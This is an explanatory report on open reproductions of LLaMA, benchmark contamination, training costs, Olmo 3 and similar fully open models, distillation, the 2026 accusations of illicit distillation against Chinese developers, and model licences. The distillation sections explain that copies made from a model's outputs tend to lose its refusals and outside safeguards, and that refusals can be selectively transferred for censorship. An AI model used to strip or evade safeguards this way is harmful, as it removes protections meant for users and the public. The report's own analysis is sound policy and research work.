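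OpenLLaMA's tiny lead in the average depends on a single row, the length-adjusted score on ARC-easy, where OpenLLaMA gets 0.68 and LLaMA 0.52. Without that row, LLaMA is slightly ahead. The average also counts several tests twice, with and without the length adjustment. LLaMA has the higher score in 12 of the 21 rows and OpenLLaMA in nine. These results suggest that the two models are about equally good at these tests.

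OpenLLaMA also helps in judging the explanations for RedPajama-INCITE's shortfall, because Geng and Liu trained it on the same dataset but with LLaMA's architecture and learning rate. On the six scores that appear in both teams' tables, OpenLLaMA averages 66.2% and RedPajama-INCITE 65.2%. That difference is small, since the two teams' HellaSwag scores for LLaMA differ by more (73% and 76.2%). So on these six tests at least, the older number format and the Pythia architecture seem to have lowered RedPajama-INCITE's scores only slightly. Neither team reports a HELM score for OpenLLaMA, so this comparison doesn't explain the gap on HELM.

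### Test questions in the training data

Geng and Liu left two tests, CB and WSC, out of their average because OpenLLaMA did suspiciously well on them. CB (CommitmentBank) tests whether a model can tell if a text commits its author to a claim, and WSC (the Winograd Schema Challenge) tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to. Geng and Liu suspected contamination, meaning that test questions had got into the training data. A model that has been trained on a question may have memorised the answer, so a high score is weak evidence of its ability.

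*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways that test questions get into training data. A dataset may include the test's own files from a code repository, or blog posts and teaching material that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning data can contain similar questions, and some developers add test questions on purpose to raise their scores. Anyone who rebuilds a dataset from GitHub and the web can pick up test questions in the first two ways. The risk may be higher for RedPajama than for LLaMA, because RedPajama's snapshots are newer and published tests had more time to spread before they were taken.

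Elazar and colleagues searched four datasets directly for questions from 82 test sets, checking whether all the parts of a question, such as a passage and the statement about it, occurred together in one document. RedPajama was the most contaminated. It contained more than half of the questions from eight test sets, and all of the questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect. They also found WSC in the data, which supports Geng and Liu's suspicion. However, 67 of the 82 test sets hardly appeared in any of the four datasets.

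The search also found two tests that Geng and Liu had kept, RTE and WiC. They had looked for suspicious scores, which reveal contamination only when it helps the model a lot. It evidently didn't on WiC, where each question has two choices and OpenLLaMA got 51%, about as good as guessing. One reason may be that Elazar and colleagues searched for the questions without the answers, so the matching text may not have included answers for the model to memorise. COPA is a problem for RedPajama-INCITE because it is one of the eight tests in that model's harness average, and the model beats LLaMA on it by three points.

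Contamination is hard to measure even with access to the training data. The standard method searches for long runs of identical words in the test and training data. *WinoWhat* (2025) points out that this requires access to all the training data and can miss rephrased questions. The effect on scores also varies. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that 132 Winograd questions were in the training data, yet the model did only 2.6% worse on the questions that the overlap check had not flagged.

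The first LLaMA's training data is contaminated too. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found substantially more contamination in it than in the Pile for nearly every test. HellaSwag and PIQA, both part of the OpenLLaMA comparison, were among the tests with high levels in both datasets. Anyone who follows Meta's recipe faithfully will probably pick up much of the same contamination. That makes the comparison between copy and original somewhat fairer, but both sets of scores less reliable as measures of ability.

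Weber and colleagues acknowledge that they did no thorough contamination analysis of the RedPajama datasets. Together AI took more care with the data it used to fine-tune RedPajama-INCITE to follow instructions. It searched that data for overlaps with HELM and removed 137 of 1,069 tasks and 5.2 million of 93.3 million examples. The fine-tuned model scored 0.492 on HELM, above LLaMA's 0.472, but it had been trained on many tasks of this kind, while LLaMA was a base model.

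### The computing a reproduction needs

A simple formula gives the amount of computing in a training run:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). To predict the next token, the program uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating the corrections takes about twice as many, because the program has to work out how the error depends on each weight and also on the numbers that each layer received from the one before. The total is six operations per weight per token. The formula ignores some of the work in the attention step, which is small for models and texts of this size.

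For OpenLLaMA 7B,

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Geng and Liu measured a speed of just over 2,200 tokens per second on each chip. At that rate, training on 1 trillion tokens takes about 126,000 chip-hours, or about ten days on 512 chips. Each dollar in the hourly price of a chip adds about $126,000 to the cost of the run.

Touvron and colleagues report 82,432 processor-hours for the smallest LLaMA. The number of operations is practically the same, so the difference in processor-hours comes from the speed of the hardware and how well the software uses it. Meta's Nvidia A100 processors each handled about 3,400 tokens per second.

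The figure covers one successful run and excludes any trial runs and the training that Geng and Liu had to abandon because of the faulty tokenizer. This extra work can use much more computing than the final run. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the LLaMA models consumed about 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which only 777 went to the final training of all four. A team that copies a published recipe can skip most of the experiments behind it, so a reproduction is considerably cheaper than the original.

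Retraining was still too expensive for most university groups to pay for themselves. Google provided part of the computing for OpenLLaMA, and Stability AI provided it for a 13-billion-parameter version. RedPajama-INCITE used supercomputer time granted by the US government. Neither project went on to the larger models, so neither gave commercial users a replacement for the strongest LLaMA. By the same formula, that 65-billion-parameter model took about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly 14 times as much as the smallest one.

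### Equal scores and different behaviour

A reproduction tests the original paper, because a noticeably worse model may mean that the paper's description lacks something important. OpenLLaMA's near tie suggests that Touvron and colleagues described their smallest model well enough for someone else to match its average on common tests, and that the exact choice of snapshots and classifier didn't matter much for that purpose. RedPajama-INCITE's shortfall is harder to interpret, because it could come from a gap in Meta's description of the data or from the several other ways its makers departed from the recipe.

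Neither result shows that a copy behaves like LLaMA. The number-by-number comparison that Lightning AI used for Lit-LLaMA doesn't work with newly trained weights, so developers rely on test scores, which are a much weaker check. If two models each answer 55% of the questions correctly, there could still be as many as 90% of the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

The first version of OpenLLaMA matches LLaMA's average score, but its tokenizer makes it unusable for writing code. The smallest LLaMA solved 10.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on its first attempt. The average doesn't reflect this difference because none of the 21 scores involves writing code.

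Touvron and colleagues tested LLaMA for toxic language and social bias, but the OpenLLaMA comparison covers neither. OpenLLaMA was trained on partly different web pages and may have picked up different faults. Researchers who find a flaw in one model therefore have to test the other before concluding that it has the same flaw.

OpenLM Research soon stopped trying to match LLaMA's data. In July 2023 it released a second version of its 7-billion-parameter model, trained on RefinedWeb, a web dataset from the makers of the Falcon models, together with a large collection of code and the smaller parts of RedPajama. Its average rose to 0.56, and it could handle code. Weber and colleagues later found a similar advantage for RefinedWeb in a small experiment, in which they trained models with 468 million parameters on 100 billion tokens from various datasets. The model trained on RefinedWeb averaged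 37.9% on their tests, compared with 35.6% for the one trained on RedPajama-V1's Common Crawl portion. Developers still used RedPajama as raw material, including for the first OLMo, a predecessor of today's fully open Olmo 3.

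## Later reproductions, and copying a model from its outputs

RedPajama and OpenLLaMA could only approximate LLaMA's training data, because Meta had described the data without releasing it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data for its Olmo models, along with whatever else another team would need to train them again. Anyone with access to a model can also copy it without its training data or weights, by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers.

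### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the larger base model was trained in three stages. Pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, about four times as much as the largest LLaMA was trained on. The second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning. The team ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights. The last stage used another 100 billion tokens, with many long documents, so that the model could handle texts of about 65,000 tokens.

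Ettinger and colleagues then made several versions of each base model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering. To train it, they first fine-tuned the base model on worked solutions. Next they trained it on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Finally they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check which attempts succeeded. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without writing out its reasoning first.

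By the formula in the previous section, pretraining the larger model took about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, twice as much as the largest LLaMA. The whole process lasted about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. This figure excludes the work of finding the recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. It also excludes an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think. Ai2's *Olmo 3* reports that the team continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 processors to make it, which adds about $226,000 at the same price.

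The release includes the exact mix of tokens for each stage, the larger pools the team drew them from, and smaller samples for people with less computing power. Ai2 also published checkpoints from every stage, the training logs, and the code for data preparation, training and evaluation. Another team could therefore repeat the run without the guesses about snapshots and filter thresholds that Weber and colleagues had to make for RedPajama.

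Ettinger and colleagues compared the base model with others on five groups of tests that they had also used to guide its development. They held back four more tests until after the release. The averages below are simple means of their figures.

| Base model | Weights (billions) | Type | Maths | Code | Average, five groups | Average, four held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 | Fully open | 61.9 | 39.7 | 68.3 | 44.7 |
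| K2-V2 | 70 | Fully open | 72.9 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Marin | 32 | Fully open | 49.3 | 30.8 | 64.2 | 40.6 |
| Apertus | 70 | Fully open | 39.7 | 23.3 | 57.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | Open-weight | 64.7 | 48.3 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | Open-weight | 63.2 | 41.6 | 69.0 | 44.7 |

Olmo 3 is clearly the best fully open model of its size in this table. Ettinger and colleagues also claim that it outperforms K2-V2, from the LLM360 project, but their revised table no longer supports this. It uses a K2-V2 checkpoint from January 2026, after Olmo 3's release. That checkpoint scores slightly higher on average than Olmo 3 and has more than twice as many weights.

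The five-group average probably overstates Olmo 3's performance relative to the open-weight models. One of the groups includes CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. Gemma 3 scores 12.4 on CoQA when it has to write the answer, but 95.8 on the same kind of questions in multiple-choice form, so the low score probably reflects the form of its answers more than its understanding. Without that group, Qwen 2.5's lead over Olmo 3 grows from 2.3 points to 5.7. On the held-out tests, Qwen 2.5 leads Olmo 3 by 11 points, although Gemma 3 has no lead there.

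The reasoning models are closer. Over 16 tests, Olmo 3.1 Think averages 75.9 and Qwen 3 32B averages 75.1, although Qwen 3's developers used about six times as many training tokens. Olmo's average is higher only because of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions and on which Olmo scores 68.1 and Qwen 37.3. Without IFBench, Qwen leads by about a point, and it scores higher on nine of the 16 tests. Its largest lead is on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where it scores 67.3 and Olmo 57.5. Olmo does better on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, scoring 78.1 to Qwen's 70.9. On these tests, at this size, a fully open reasoning model has about caught up with the open-weight Qwen 3.

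### What other developers release

Only some of the other open releases let an outsider repeat the training.

| Model | Developer | Weights (billions) | Published with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss universities and national supercomputing centre | 8 and 70 | Training data and code |
| Marin | Stanford University | 8 and 32 | Training data and code |
| Instella | AMD | 3 | Datasets, training code and settings, evaluation code |
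| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Nvidia | 30, with 3 active at a time | Part of the training data, training pipelines, reinforcement-learning recipes |

The Swiss team trained Apertus on text in more than 1,800 languages and released it under Apache 2.0 in September 2025. The scores above are for that first version. Ettinger and colleagues made their comparison before version 1.5 came out in July 2026, so their table can't show how far the newer version has closed the gap.

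A full release saves the next team work, as *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The team adapted Ai2's training program to AMD's processors, used an Olmo tokenizer, and pretrained on 4.07 trillion tokens from a mixture that Ai2 had already assembled. For the last step of fine-tuning, they used Ai2's preference data for OLMo 2. The network still uses RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE, as LLaMA does.

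The data Liu and colleagues made themselves included 28.5 million tokens of arithmetic exercises. They had a Qwen model turn each problem in the training part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, into a small program. They then changed the numbers and reran the program to produce new questions with reliable answers. They report the best results among fully open models of this size, but Instella's GSM8K score is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability because the model was trained on many variants of the same kind of problem.

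Nvidia's model processes images, video and audio as well as text. Nvidia released only part of the data, so the model counts as open-weight, though its release is more complete than most. Nvidia's own licence allows commercial use.

### Whether Ai2 will keep training Olmo

Ai2's ability to keep making such models came into doubt in March 2026. 陳 reported in *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟* that Ai2 was sharply cutting its spending on open models. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and the Olmo co-lead Hanna Hajishirzi were leaving for Microsoft with two other senior people. Ai2's chairman, Bill Hilf, said that a non-profit could hardly compete using charitable funding with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Reports in June that Ai2 might stop training Olmo from scratch were therefore believable.

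Ai2's statements don't confirm them. In May, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that a new computing cluster was running, as part of a project to which the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia had committed $152 million. Iz Beltagy, the Olmo team's research lead, said the planned work included "scaled pretraining". Ai2 also estimated in the announcement that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases, which is much of the reason for sharing that work.

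On 30 November Ai2 released five base models trained from scratch. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives their sizes as 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and the release includes the data, the code and 1,707 checkpoints. Most of their layers are recurrent, which means they keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. None of the models uses RoPE. The largest matches SmolLM3, an open model of similar size, though it was trained on less than half as much text.

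So Ai2 was still pretraining models at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale. The largest Olmicro was trained with about a twelfth of the compute used for Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model. In a second post that day, Ai2 presented Olmicro as the first of four open releases that week. Ai2 did not announce a larger Olmo or an end to the series in either post.

### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model, with a paper on its training that explained the reinforcement learning in some detail. DeepSeek withheld the training data and code, so R1 was open-weight but not fully open, and a team that wanted to repeat the work had to supply its own problems, solutions and software. DeepSeek also released several smaller models, made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on examples generated with R1.

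Hugging Face soon started Open-R1 to fill in the missing parts. The team planned to copy the smaller models first and then attempt the reinforcement learning. For the first step, they published a dataset of about 350,000 solutions written by R1. A 7-billion-weight model trained on them performed about as well as DeepSeek's own model of that size. This reproduced DeepSeek's method for making the small models, but it needed R1's solutions, so it didn't show how to make R1 itself.

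OpenThoughts, a collaboration between universities and companies, studied which questions and answers best teach models to reason. Its third open dataset contains 1.2 million worked examples written by QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model. A 7-billion-weight model the team trained on this dataset solved 53% of the 2025 AIME problems, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's small model, whose training data was undisclosed. The Olmo team later built on the OpenThoughts dataset, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), an account by Nathan Lambert of Ai2.

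The reinforcement learning was harder to study. DeepSeek had shown that it could work directly on a base model, without first training the model on worked solutions. Other researchers tried this mostly on Qwen models, whose training data is secret. In some of these experiments, rewarding answers at random improved scores as much as rewarding correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues explain that contamination can cause this, because reinforcement then only brings out answers the model has memorised.

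To get around this problem, they released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-weight models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, on mathematics, code, instruction following or a mixture. The team searched for overlaps between the reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training data, and removed them. Researchers can repeat this search, which they can't do for Qwen or R1. They can therefore test R1's method in the open, but on models a tiny fraction of R1's size.

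### How distillation works

Much of this work relied on distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. It usually takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts that cover the wanted skills, from people, existing datasets or another model.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, sometimes several for each prompt.
3. Filter the answers. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run code against tests. For essays or image descriptions, another model may do the grading.
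4. Fine-tune the student on the prompts and the remaining answers.

In the last step, the training program takes a prompt $x$ and the teacher's answer, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token adds 0.69 to the total if the student gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 at 0.9. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages, and it requires only text from the teacher.

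Stanford University's Alpaca, from March 2023, was an early and cheap example. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Those 24 processor-hours were a tiny fraction of what Meta had used to pretrain the same model. Alpaca learned to answer instructions in much the same way as OpenAI's model, but most of its knowledge came from LLaMA.

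Nvidia uses distillation on a far larger scale and names the teacher models. According to The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model*, training used about 717 billion tokens. Much of the synthetic data consists of image captions, question-answer pairs and written reasoning generated by several Qwen models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.1V and DeepSeek-OCR, all of which are open-weight. Nvidia also used two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to help with filtering.

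A student model can also learn from the contrast between two teachers. For the preference stage of Olmo 3 Think, the team used answers from Qwen 3 32B as the good examples and answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the bad ones. According to Lambert, the student learns from the difference between the two answers, so the good one doesn't have to be excellent.

Olmo's use of other models complicates the claim that it is fully open. Lambert says the team distilled both the Think and the Instruct versions from leading models, some of them closed. arg min's *Open and Shut* asks whether a model still counts as fully open if its training data includes text from Qwen and GPT-4, whose own training data is secret, though it doesn't take a purist view. Olmo 3 qualifies by the usual definition, since Ai2 has published that text and anyone can train on it. But nobody outside Alibaba can trace a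 mistake in a Qwen answer back to the data that caused it, and nobody can regenerate the dataset exactly once a closed model used to produce it has been withdrawn.

### The accusations of 2026

Many developers of closed models forbid customers to train competing models on the models' outputs. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its model Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

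| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Skills it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Acting as an agent, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces training data for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers for use in another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

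Anthropic attributes the accounts to the companies with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It summarises this evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make its claims wrong.

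The numbers are a poor guide to how much the three companies gained. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges, but that was still about three times as many as Stanford had needed for Alpaca. Anthropic says the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models, but it gives no measurement to support this. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies know which answers they used.

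Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, reported that CNN had asked all three companies for comment but included no reply from any of them. Shortly before, OpenAI had made a similar accusation in a memo to a US House committee, which TechInformed dates to 12 February. DeepSeek had not publicly answered that either. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the case in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation itself is ordinary, but objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and competitors' use of the results.

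The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to make it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected that evidence of distillation was lacking, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

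Anthropic made more specific allegations in September. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude, returned Claude's answers as Kimi's own, and later used them for training. If so, Kimi's users unknowingly supplied Moonshot with realistic prompts to go with Claude's strong answers. China's commerce ministry had already said the general charge of industrial distillation had no "factual or legal" basis. Anthropic says in the introduction to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation case involved a model of its Fable or Mythos class, its most capable.

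### What distillation copies

Distillation transfers a model's behaviour on the kinds of prompts the copier chose. A student model trained on Claude's coding sessions may learn how to divide up a task, when to run a test and what to do when the test fails. It doesn't receive Claude's weights, design or training data, and it may learn little about subjects the prompts didn't cover. It can also learn Claude's mistakes if the filter doesn't remove them.

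The student model must already be capable before it learns from another model's outputs. Olmo 3's team spent about 47 of the 56 days on the base model and nine on everything afterwards, including fine-tuning on other models' answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning each raised the scores beyond what imitation had achieved. A developer that distils a closed model can save much of the cost of finding and checking good examples, but it still has to pay for pretraining unless it starts from someone else's open weights, as Stanford did.

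Whether the student refuses harmful requests depends largely on its training examples. It will learn to refuse if they include enough refusals. But someone who wants to copy coding skills has little reason to ask about weapons, and a filter that keeps only useful answers will discard any refusals that do turn up. Anthropic says that models made by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the teacher's safeguards. It cites no experiment, but the claim is plausible for these reasons.

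Developers can choose which refusals to transfer. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used Claude's rewordings of questions about dissidents and party leaders to teach its own models to steer away from censored topics. A company that runs a closed model may also screen requests with a separate program or suspend suspicious accounts. These safeguards are outside the model and don't transfer, so the student's developer would have to build them again.

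## What the licences allow, and whether they can be enforced

Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer cut them off by suspending their accounts. The developer's main remaining control is the licence. Some developers publish weights under ordinary software licences and rely on the law to deal with misuse. Others have written licences that list forbidden uses, hoping to prevent some harm.

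### Seven licences compared

The table compares three software licences (the GPL, Apache 2.0 and MIT) with four written for AI models. OpenMDW comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. BigScience wrote its Responsible AI License (RAIL) for BLOOM, its 2022 multilingual model. Moonshot published the Kimi K3 licence with the model's weights in July 2026.

| Licence | What it covers | Commercial use | Forbidden uses | Duties when passing on copies or altered versions | Rules on outputs |
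|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL version 3 | Software, such as LLaMA's original code | Allowed | None | Use the same licence and provide the source code | None, unless the output itself contains protected parts of the program |
| Apache 2.0 | Software, though developers often put it on weights | Allowed | None | Include the licence and notices, and mark changed files | None |
| MIT | Software, though developers often put it on weights | Allowed | None | Include the licence and copyright notice | None |
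| OpenMDW 1.1 | A whole model release: design, weights, data, documents, code | Allowed | None | Include the licence and notices of origin | Expressly none |
| BLOOM's RAIL 1.0 | The BLOOM models, altered versions and accompanying material | Allowed | A list that includes illegal, discriminatory and harmful uses | Pass on the same use restrictions | BigScience claims no rights, but the use restrictions apply |
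| Llama 4 Community License | Weights, code and documentation | Allowed, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release | A long list that includes military use, malware and fraud | Include the licence and a notice, display "Built with Llama", and begin a new model's name with "Llama" | A published model trained on them needs a name that begins with "Llama" |
| Kimi K3 License | Weights, settings, code and documentation | Allowed, but model hosts above $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate agreement | None beyond a duty to obey the law | Include the notice; the largest products must display "Kimi K3" | None |

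The Linux Foundation thought models needed a licence of their own because a release mixes code, weights, documents and sometimes data, and a different kind of legal right may cover each, Dolan (2026) explains in *For Approval*, a letter on the foundation's behalf. Academic researchers who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework had also struggled to choose a licence for every part. OpenMDW therefore grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in one short text. Dolan lists 19 Nvidia models under version 1.1 of the licence, along with models from Arcee AI and Poolside. A user who sues, claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, loses all rights under the licence unless the other side sued first. Apache 2.0 has a similar clause, but only for patents.

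The Llama 4 licence is much longer. Meta's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, the download page for one of the models, prints it in full. The limit of 700 million users dates from Llama 2, when Fortune (2023) described it as a move to lock out rivals. The limit excludes only companies that had already reached that size in the month before the release, so a start-up that later grows past it keeps its licence.

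Meta lists the forbidden uses in a separate policy, which forms part of the licence. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences, reproduces it as *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*. Besides the uses in the table, the policy forbids espionage, spam, unlicensed medical or legal practice, and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also forbids removing safety measures, which is awkward for researchers who study how easily fine-tuning removes them. However, this ban appears under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights, so it may cover only removal that does either.

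The policy also withholds the licence for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals who live in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. This restriction has no obvious connection with misuse. Both published Llama 4 models are multimodal, so on this wording a company based in Paris may not build on either, though it may use a product that someone else has built.

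Moonshot's licences restrict large businesses but not particular uses of its models. Its earlier model K2 carried the MIT licence with one added paragraph, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That paragraph required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 License keeps this rule and adds a stricter one for companies that rent out access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates had more than $20 million in total revenue in any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to Kimi, the company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Purely internal use is exempt from both rules.

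BigScience (2022) licensed the resources it used to develop BLOOM under Apache 2.0, but wanted tighter terms for the model itself. Anyone who offers BLOOM to others must hold them to the same use restrictions. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that a closely related licence lets people put a modified model under any licence they like, provided they copy the use restrictions into it. BigScience also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no connection to downloaded copies that would let it do so.

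Broad restrictions can also rule out good uses. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that one clause threatened work on hiding messages in machine-written text, which could one day help people get round censorship.

### The definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software. Two of its ten criteria prohibit discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. A licence that forbids military use discriminates against a field of endeavour, and one that sets special terms for large companies discriminates against persons or groups. By this definition, the BLOOM, Llama 4 and Kimi K3 licences are not open source. The European Open Source AI Index also records that OSI does not recognise the Llama 4 licence.

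This older definition concerns the licence, so a model can meet it while its developer keeps the training data secret. In October 2024 OSI published a separate definition for AI, built on the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make these freedoms usable, a developer has to supply the "preferred form" for modifying the system. The GPL defines source code in almost the same words, and for an ordinary program the preferred form is the text that programmers write. The preferred form of a language model is less obvious, because fine-tuning needs only the weights, but retraining the model to exclude a set of test questions or pirated books needs the data too.

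OSI's answer was to require the weights, the complete code for training and preparing the data, and what it calls data information. The Open Source Initiative defines this as enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, a late draft, lists what a developer must provide:

1. A description of all the training data, including any that the developer can't share, with its origin and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it.
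2. A list of all the publicly available data and where to find it.
3. A list of all the data that other parties supply, including for a fee.

The draft asked for "a detailed description", which OSI tightened to "the complete description" in the final version.

LLaMA's paper would probably have failed this requirement, given how much the RedPajama team had to guess. The definition also sets no measure of equivalence, so people could dispute whether OpenLLaMA's near tie with LLaMA on common tests makes it "substantially equivalent".

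Critics who want a stricter rule argue that a description can't replace the data. BigDATAwire (2024) points out that a developer can meet the definition without releasing any training data. Outsiders would then have to trust the description, and couldn't search the text for test questions as Elazar and colleagues did with RedPajama. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* says the aim is to let others reproduce the system from the same or similar data. All Things Open defends the compromise on legal grounds. European copyright law lets developers train on protected text but not redistribute it, so requiring the full dataset would confine open-source AI to smaller collections. It would also rule out models trained on private data such as medical records.

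Companies that publish weights but say little about their data, by contrast, had reason to find even the description too demanding. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* predicted that Meta would be among them. It also quoted Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, who supported the definition as a step towards transparency among the largest developers. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, also backed the definition, arguing that a stricter rule would disqualify much otherwise open work.

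The compromise seems reasonable as a definition, since developers often can't lawfully publish all their data. But the critics are right that a description falls well short for checking what a model has learned from. Few prominent developers meet even this softer rule. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that OSI's definition asks for.

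That count depends on which models Mozilla chose, since fully open models such as Apertus and Olmo 3 do come with their data. Mozilla's method is also slightly unclear, because the note under its chart lists the ten points of the older definition of open source software, none of which concerns training data. Still, the result fits a wider pattern in which developers release the weights but not the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, but adds that this doesn't mean they meet OSI's definition of open source AI.

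Dolan submitted OpenMDW to OSI for approval in August 2026. During the review, the lawyer McCoy Smith explained that OSI judges AI licences against both the software definition and the AI definition (quoted in Fontana, 2026, *For Approval*). OSI had not decided when Open Source For You covered the submission. Even if OSI approves OpenMDW, a developer could release weights alone under it, and the model would then have an open-source licence without being open-source AI.

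### From misuse to a remedy

Meta's policy forbids using Llama models to write fraudulent emails. To enforce this ban against a fraudster, someone has to notice the misuse and find out who is responsible. Meta then needs a legal right that the fraudster has violated, and a remedy that stops the fraud or deters others.

Meta is unlikely to notice if someone uses its model for fraud, because the model runs on the fraudster's own computer and sends no data back to Meta. Meta's policy gives an email address for reporting violations, but this relies on other people recognising the model's output, and a victim can rarely tell which model was used to write a fraudulent email.

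Finding the person responsible is no easier. Meta's download page asks for a full legal name, date of birth and organisation, but a fraudster can lie. He can also avoid the form by downloading one of the many copies that others have compressed or fine-tuned, or by getting the files from a friend.

Even if Meta finds him, its rights are uncertain, because the weights may not be protected by copyright. A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, such as making copies, so if there is no copyright in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them. Copyright generally protects a person's creative expression, while a training program calculates the weights automatically, mostly from text that belongs to others. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices when they selected the data and designed the training, but it would have to persuade a court that those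 choices give it a copyright in the resulting numbers.

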